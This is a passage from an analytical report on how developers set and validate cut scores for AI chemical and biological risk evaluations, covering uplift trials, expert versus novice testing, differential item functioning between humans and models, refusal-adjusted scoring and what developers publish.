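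This design suits CB-2 better than a comparison with the internet does, because CB-2 concerns whether a model can replace a rare specialist. But five teams is a very small sample, and the specialists also had the model. A cleaner trial would compare generalists who have the model with specialists who don't. Anthropic still judged the model below CB-2, because experts found its judgement poor and its ideas unoriginal. MCNAIR agrees with the conclusion but notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemical weapons.

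The newest results are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card on two exercises with 16 participants each, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

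These figures suggest that AI saved a lot of time, but they are opinions about what would have happened without it. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Results from a small group working without the model would be more persuasive than either set of opinions. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but fairly objects that Anthropic has not said clearly what higher number would have changed the answer. Publishing a threshold in advance would resolve this objection.

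Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping trials leaves fewer labelled models for computing a cut score.

### What enough labels would cost

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. METR estimates that creating the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and that creating LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests, cost $2.9 million. METR considers it harder to find people who can run such a trial well than to fund one.

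Trials do not have to cover every model. Suppose 16 models score 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 95 on an automated test, and the organisers know that the top one is above the threshold. They want to find the lowest-scoring model above the threshold. If a higher score always means at least as much uplift, they can run the first trial on the model in the middle, which scored 55.

If the trial labels that model "above", the answer is among the lower eight models; otherwise it is among the upper eight. Each further trial halves the range, to four models, then two, then one. With error-free labels, four trials are enough. If the organisers don't know in advance that at least one model is above the threshold, they may need a fifth.

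| Plan, at the scale of the 2025 trial | Participants | Weeks of laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 15 uncertain models, one after another | 2,295 | 120 |
| Halve the range each time, one model per trial | 612 | 32 |
| Test three models at once, in two rounds | 612 | 16 |

The last plan compares three models with one internet-only group. In the first round, the organisers test the models that scored 35, 55 and 75, which narrows the answer to four candidates. A second round with three more models identifies the right one. Each round has four groups of about 76 people, so the two rounds need as many participants as four separate trials but take half as long. METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding a model is straightforward, so this plan would probably be cheaper too.

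Four separate trials at $1.9 million each would cost $7.6 million, which a large developer could afford. Time is a bigger problem, because METR suggests running trials about twice a year, and four in a row would take two years at that rate. Developers released four frontier models during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial. The cut score would therefore always be based on older models, although it could still apply to new ones if the relation between test score and uplift stayed the same.

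The figure of 612 also assumes that completion rates in each trial will be near the planned 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, which is optimistic. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, so four trials would need about 2,800 participants. Making the task somewhat easier would be a much cheaper solution, provided that the task still reflected the threshold.

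### What one wrong label does

Suppose that in the example with 16 models, the lowest-scoring dangerous model scored 45. The cut score should then be between 40 and 45. The first trial tests the model that scored 55. This model is dangerous, but by chance the trial labels it "below".

The organisers now search only the upper eight models. They test those that scored 75, 65 and 60, and correctly label all three "above". They conclude that models are dangerous from a score of 60 upwards, and put the cut score between 55 and 60. The models that scored 45, 50 and 55 are therefore classified as safe, although they are dangerous. The later trials could not correct the earlier error because none of them tested a model that scored below 55.

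If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right is only 66 per cent. But large errors should be less common than small ones. A model far above the cut will usually give uplift well above the bar, so even a modest trial should detect it. Most wrong labels will go to models close to the cut, where a mistake moves the cut score less.

Repeating the trials of the models on either side of the cut score would catch most single labelling mistakes, because when only one label is wrong, the mislabelled model always ends up next to the cut, as the model at 55 does here. This check requires two more trials. The organisers could also leave a doubtful model unlabelled and test its neighbour instead, which is safer than forcing a yes-or-no label.

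Correct labels can mislead in the same way if uplift doesn't rise consistently with the test score. In Anthropic's protocol trials, biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures on average than those with the older Opus 4.5. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, so the difference may not be due to the models. But a search that halves the range each time works reliably only if models with higher scores give more uplift, so a cautious developer would check this by testing a few models outside the final range.

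### Novices or experts

Hong and colleagues tested beginners, but some critics think they should have tested experts. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model before beginners do. By the time a model helps beginners succeed, it may long since have helped trained people past the few obstacles that were stopping them. Some past attackers also had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior researcher at a US army laboratory.

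The argument for testing beginners is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would use a biological weapon given the chance, a country of 300 million people contains about 300 such people, while a population of 200,000 biologists would contain 0.2 on average. A small increase in beginners' success could then matter more than a large increase in experts' success. The calculation assumes that biologists are no more likely than others to want such a weapon, and it ignores how much further an expert would get than a beginner.

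There is little evidence about whether experts or novices gain more from access to a model. In a trial that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students planned stages of making a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

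Anthropic's expert testers give some support to each side. Several who tried Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors into their plans.

The wording of the threshold settles much of the dispute for someone setting a cut score. High and CB-1 concern people with basic technical training, so those are the people to test. Hong and colleagues came fairly close, since half their participants were from biological fields and about a third were from other technical ones. The Critical level in biology and CB-2 concern experts and the replacement of rare specialists, so a trial with beginners can't show whether a model has reached either one. The same automated test may therefore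 need two cut scores.

An expert trial could also give early warning for the lower threshold. If experts begin to gain a lot from a new model, the developer would have a reason to start a trial with beginners immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

No published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift for experts. METR wants pilots to begin now but expects them to be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define. Experts also vary greatly, so two small groups might be unequal before the trial starts.

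One remedy is to have every expert do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without it, with half of them using the model first. Each expert's score with the model is then compared with their own score without it. If an expert's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.8, ten experts tested this way give as precise an estimate as 100 divided into two groups. At a correlation of 0.5, 25 experts are needed for the same precision. The tasks must be equally hard, and different enough that an expert who used the model first can't reuse its advice on the second task.

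## Checking a human-based cut score on models and reporting it

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers will probably keep basing many cut scores on the test results of human novices and experts. These cut scores apply to models only if a given score reflects the same ability in a model as in a person. Evaluators can partly check this by comparing which questions people and models answer correctly. They can check it more directly by testing whether models above the cut score help people more in practice than models below it.

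### Equal scores, different abilities

Psychologists call this assumption measurement invariance. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) use a definition from 1993, which requires that examinees of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability), where F is the distribution of the scores X. A test calibrated on one population may not work on another, which is why nobody would give young children an exam written for older adolescents. Sühr and colleagues conclude that AI needs its own tests.

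That conclusion goes further than a cut score requires. A developer only has to show that a model at the cut score would be about as useful to a novice as a person with the same score, not that the model understands virology as a virologist does. But this weaker claim can fail if people and models earn their points on different questions. A virologist might reach 50 per cent by judging photographs of cells, and a model by recalling published procedures.

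A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people and models of equal overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes a traditional check for DIF. Holland and Thayer introduced it in 1988, based on a method Mantel and Haenszel published for biostatistics in 1959. The analyst sorts examinees into bands by score and compares people with models inside each band. In this invented example, 60 people and 60 models judge from a photograph whether a cell culture is healthy.

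| Score on the other questions | People who were right | Models that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 30 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Middle | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| High | 8 of 10 (80%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| **All** | **32 of 60 (53%)** | **32 of 60 (53%)** |

People do 20 percentage points better than the models in every band. The question looks equally hard for both groups in the bottom row's totals only because more of the models are in the high band.

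To combine the bands, the analyst multiplies the number of people who were right in each band by the number of models that were wrong, divides by the number of examinees in that band, and adds up the results. The analyst then does the same with the people who were wrong and the models that were right. Here the sums are 6.39 and 2.56, and their ratio is 2.5. So at equal ability, a person's odds of a correct answer are about two and a half times a model's. Under ETS guidelines, a ratio of 2 or more, or a half or less, counts as large.

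If 30 questions on a 100-question test had a 20-point gap like this one, a model would score about 6 points lower than an equally able person. A human-based cut score of 50 should then be lowered to 44 for models, or raised to 56 if the gaps favoured models. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, but the model may still lack the skill that matters most in a laboratory.

Experts should therefore look at each flagged question before anyone removes it. If models fail because the image file is blurred, the experts can remove the question. If models fail because they can't recognise dying cells, it is better to keep the question and report a separate score for similar questions.

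This check can't detect an advantage that is the same on every question, because it matches people and models by their scores on the same test. If training on a wide range of text made every question equally easier for models without making them more useful, no single question would stand out.

### What comparisons of people and models have found

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to a 22-question school chemistry test taken by 931 students and the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each test 20 times. On the chemistry test, the chatbots averaged 76 per cent and the students 71, but the two groups' scores differed widely on individual questions.

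| Chemistry question | Students, per cent | Chatbots, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in a reaction (17) | 48.4 | 97.9 |
| Concentration after several changes to a solution (16) | 42.9 | 91.7 |
| Interpreting a picture of particles in solution (6) | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| Gas volumes, with a clue in the wording (15) | 78.3 | 36.5 |

A check based on logistic regression flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions, four that favoured the chatbots and six that favoured the students. It also flagged 10 of the 40 questions on the entrance exam. Two chemistry specialists thought the chatbots did well on questions where a formal rule determined the answer, and badly on those with pictures, subtle wording or long calculations.

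Zeinfeld and colleagues also repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, so that any flagged question would be a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged many questions at least once. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam and only a few on the chemistry test, so it is the better choice. But even with logistic regression, the result for question 5, one of the ten flagged chemistry questions, was unreliable.

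The 120 chatbot results came from only six chatbots, with 20 runs each, and runs of one chatbot resemble one another far more than students do. The test with random students can't reveal errors from this, because those students were all different people. The flagged questions may therefore apply only to those six chatbots.

*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) illustrates how little a model's results can vary. On a first-year university curriculum, the AI averaged 71.1 marks out of 100 with a standard deviation of 1.5, while 128 students averaged 69.1 with a standard deviation of 15.1. Much of the difference in spread arises because the AI answered each question independently, while a student who is weak on one question is often weak on others. Regardless of the cause, repeated runs of one model do not provide examinees at many levels of ability.

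Older models often differ from people in which questions they find hard. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models from four families on 1,053 multiple-choice questions from American school assessments and Cambridge English reading tests. The models were usually surer of the right answer on questions that people found easy, but the relationship was weak. On the best set of questions, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On some history questions for ten-year-olds, they were negative. These models are far behind current ones, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its present size.

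Developers could run the same check on a virology test, and harmless models would be useful examinees for it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study that analysed 155 people and about 70 AI systems together. The method compares examinees of equal ability, so the models' scores must overlap with people's. The best current models score so far above most virologists that hardly anyone could be matched with them, so evaluators would have to use weaker models. They should also repeat the check for each new generation, since later models may not share a weakness with pictures.

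### Matching the conditions

People's and models' scores can also differ because of how they took the test. Developers have sometimes given models an easier version. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes how OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with a single correct option, whereas the experts had taken a harder version in which they had to pick out every correct statement. On the easier version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio later used the harder one, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier version therefore exaggerated both models' lead over the experts and hid the difference between the models.

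Translation can change a test as well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared AI models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, an average of 48.3 per cent of questions showed DIF relative to English. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figure was 31.8 per cent. A cut score from English-speaking experts may therefore not suit a model tested in Swahili.

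#### Time and budget

One biology task in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, has examinees model and design RNA sequences. People were to spend at most two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A September 2026 review of the public evidence on the model estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

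The estimate depends on how one prices an hour of work. At the public price, a million tokens cost $50, and Anthropic pays scientists in this field the equivalent of roughly $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours of their time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, not counting the GPU.

Giving people extra resources raises their scores and therefore the cut score, while tightly limiting the model's computing power lowers its score. Both make a dangerous model easier to miss. The reviewers suggested that Anthropic give the model more computing power, show how its score changes as computing power increases, or justify the limit.

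A better rule than equal spending is to give people and models enough time and money that more would hardly improve their scores, because an attacker could spend much more than $50. If the model's score is still rising at the highest budget, the developer should treat that score as a minimum.

#### Refusals

People who sit a test normally try to answer every question, but models are trained to refuse some dangerous ones. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, where the threshold is 80 per cent, Astra's score rises from 63.33 to a refusal-adjusted 90.00 per cent when every refusal counts as correct. These scores mean that Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and 6 wrongly, and refused or only partly answered the other 16.

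| How to treat the 16 refusals | Score, per cent | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63.3 | Below |
| Assume a random guess among four options | 70.0 | Below |
| Leave them out | 86.4 | Above |
| Count them as right | 90.0 | Above |

To reach 80 per cent, Astra would have needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, so it probably knew at least 10, unless the refused questions were much harder. They may have been, since a model is most likely to refuse to discuss the most dangerous steps.

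SecureBio leaves refusals out of its scores, while OpenAI counts them as correct to get a cautious upper limit. OpenAI's method is safer for a single decision, but it makes models hard to compare because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's apparent gains mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. The cleanest solution is to test a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI already does for several Critical tests in biology.

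#### Prior exposure

A model's training data may include the questions or close copies of them. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that newer chatbots' very high scores may reflect such exposure, which could also make a question appear to favour models. People can have an unfair advantage too, for instance if the experts who wrote the questions also provide the baseline.

Keeping a test private reduces the risk of exposure. OpenAI has never published its tacit-knowledge questions. ProtocolQA is more exposed, because a model could recognise the published procedure and spot the altered step without knowing why the experiment failed. A developer can check for exposure by writing new questions of the same kind and giving both sets to people and models. If the people find the two sets equally hard but the models do worse on the new one, exposure has probably raised the models' original scores.

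### Whether models above the cut score help more

Even with matched conditions, a model's test score may not reflect how much the model helps people. Evaluators can check by running an uplift trial with some models above the human-based cut score and some below it. If people do much better with the models above it, the trial supports the cut score. If they do badly with all the models, the cut score is too low or the test measures something that doesn't matter in practice. If they do well with all the models, the cut score is too high. The trial has to be separate from any trial used to set the cut score, or the cut score will look better supported than it is.

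Published results don't yet allow this comparison for the virology test, because the trials have used strong models. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, gives virology scores of 40 to 57 per cent for the models it compares. All are well above OpenAI's threshold of 31 per cent and the lower cut scores that other rules produce. Yet even Mythos Preview didn't meet Anthropic's standard for notable help in the trial with biologists.

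If that bar is right, all the human-based marks for the virology test are too low. But the task in that trial was hard even for experts, so the trial can't show whether the bar is right. A trial that included a model scoring about 10 per cent would be more informative, and old models that score this low cost little to run.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by Epoch AI, argue more broadly against relying on biology tests. They examined what eight AI companies had disclosed and found that multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached very high scores on most of the public tests of this kind.

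Ho and Berg considered the virology test the most informative because it asks about practical knowledge that is hard to find online. They found ProtocolQA less informative because a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. No written test covers the physical skill people gain by doing experiments, or the difficulty of getting a laboratory without attracting attention. A low score is therefore good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score leaves the risk unclear.

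Ho and Berg didn't conclude that the risk was small. Virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the tests could no longer rule out serious help from the model.

The developers concede much of this. In its report on Opus 4, which Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". It used a probabilistic model for its best estimates and was funding longer studies of laboratory skill. OpenAI says laboratory studies may change its conclusion about Astra. The 2025 laboratory trial has since addressed part of the objection about physical skill, but it provided participants with a laboratory, so it couldn't test the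 objection about access.

The argument gives standard setters a reason to use a human-based cut score mainly to clear weak models. If they use it that way, they have reason to set it low and to treat a score above it as grounds for a trial rather than proof of danger.

### What to publish with the cut score

Outsiders can't judge a cut score from the number alone. Ho and Berg give an example from the Opus 4 report. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, so the threshold would be 125 per cent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100 per cent. The report didn't give the range of possible scores.

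The table lists what a developer should publish, with invented entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | Scientists who train new laboratory staff; science graduates who have never worked with viruses |
| Sizes | 30 in each |
| Recruitment | Advertisements at eight universities; nobody who wrote a question took part |
| Classification rule | Two judges who hadn't seen the scores had to agree; they left out seven people |
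| Averages and spread | 50 and 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points in each group |
| Rule for the cut score | Halfway between the averages, chosen before anyone tested the model |
| Cut score and interval | 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 32 to 38 |
| Conditions | Internet but no AI; three hours; blank answers count as wrong |
| Date and versions | March 2026; second version of the test; wording of the capability threshold at that date |

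The interval uses the standard error from the contrasting-groups formula, which is about 1.5 points. It accounts only for chance differences in who was recruited, so the developer should report DIF and classification errors separately. For each model, the developer should also publish the score before and after adjusting for refusals.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers many of these items. It has 28 criteria in six categories, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profit groups. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Among other things, it should include the scores that would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, whether the developer chose them before running the test, and what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. All of this has to be in the report itself, because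 readers may miss details scattered across other papers.

The checklist includes the uncertainty in the model's score but not in the threshold, so a developer who follows it should add the threshold's interval. *STREAM* also assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion and still have a badly placed cut score, although readers would then have a good chance of noticing.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the criteria to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in its summary, but none met the other seven. No report gave sample questions, full details of how the developer got the model's best performance, or concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals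 but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. A reader needs both to tell whether a model clearly outscored the experts.

Some details could help an attacker, such as questions about a particular pathogen. *STREAM* lets developers withhold these if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. The size and spread of a human group would not help an attacker, so developers have little excuse for leaving them out.

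### When to set the cut score again

A test needs replacing when models approach the highest score it can measure, and they can beat experts before then. Anthropic called the virology test saturated in its report on Opus 4 because the model had exceeded the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8 per cent. Astra's later score of 55.8 per cent showed they were right.

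OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for High capability in biology, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because it believes they may be saturated. The evidence for saturation is clearer on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra's refusal-adjusted score is 90 per cent. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra scored 48.44 per cent, or 63.46 per cent with refusals counted as correct. The highest achievable score may be well below 100 per cent if some questions are ambiguous or the grading is too strict, but OpenAI doesn't say what it thinks that score is.

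Retiring the two tests would also change Astra's overall result from above the threshold on three of four tests to above it on only one of two. A reader might think the evidence of danger had weakened, although Astra's abilities would be the same. OpenAI should therefore have replacement tests ready, and have human groups take them, before it drops the old ones.

OpenAI is retiring two of its tests for Critical capability because of flaws in their design, but it published Astra's results on them a final time alongside results on three new tests. This overlap lets readers compare old and new results. If several models and the same group of experts take both an old test and a new one, the developer can also estimate which score on the new test matches the old cut score.

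A change in the capability threshold is also a reason to set a new cut score. If the threshold moves from helping novices to replacing specialists, the developer may be able to reuse ordinary virologists' scores for the lower group, but will need to recruit new people for the higher one.

The cut score may also need to change when an uplift trial classifies another model. Suppose the human-based cut score is 35 and a trial finds that a model scoring 28 gives beginners dangerous help. The developer should lower the cut score to 28 or below at once and investigate why the human groups were misleading. A harmless model that scores 40 is much weaker evidence for raising the cut score, because any cautious cut score will produce some false alarms.
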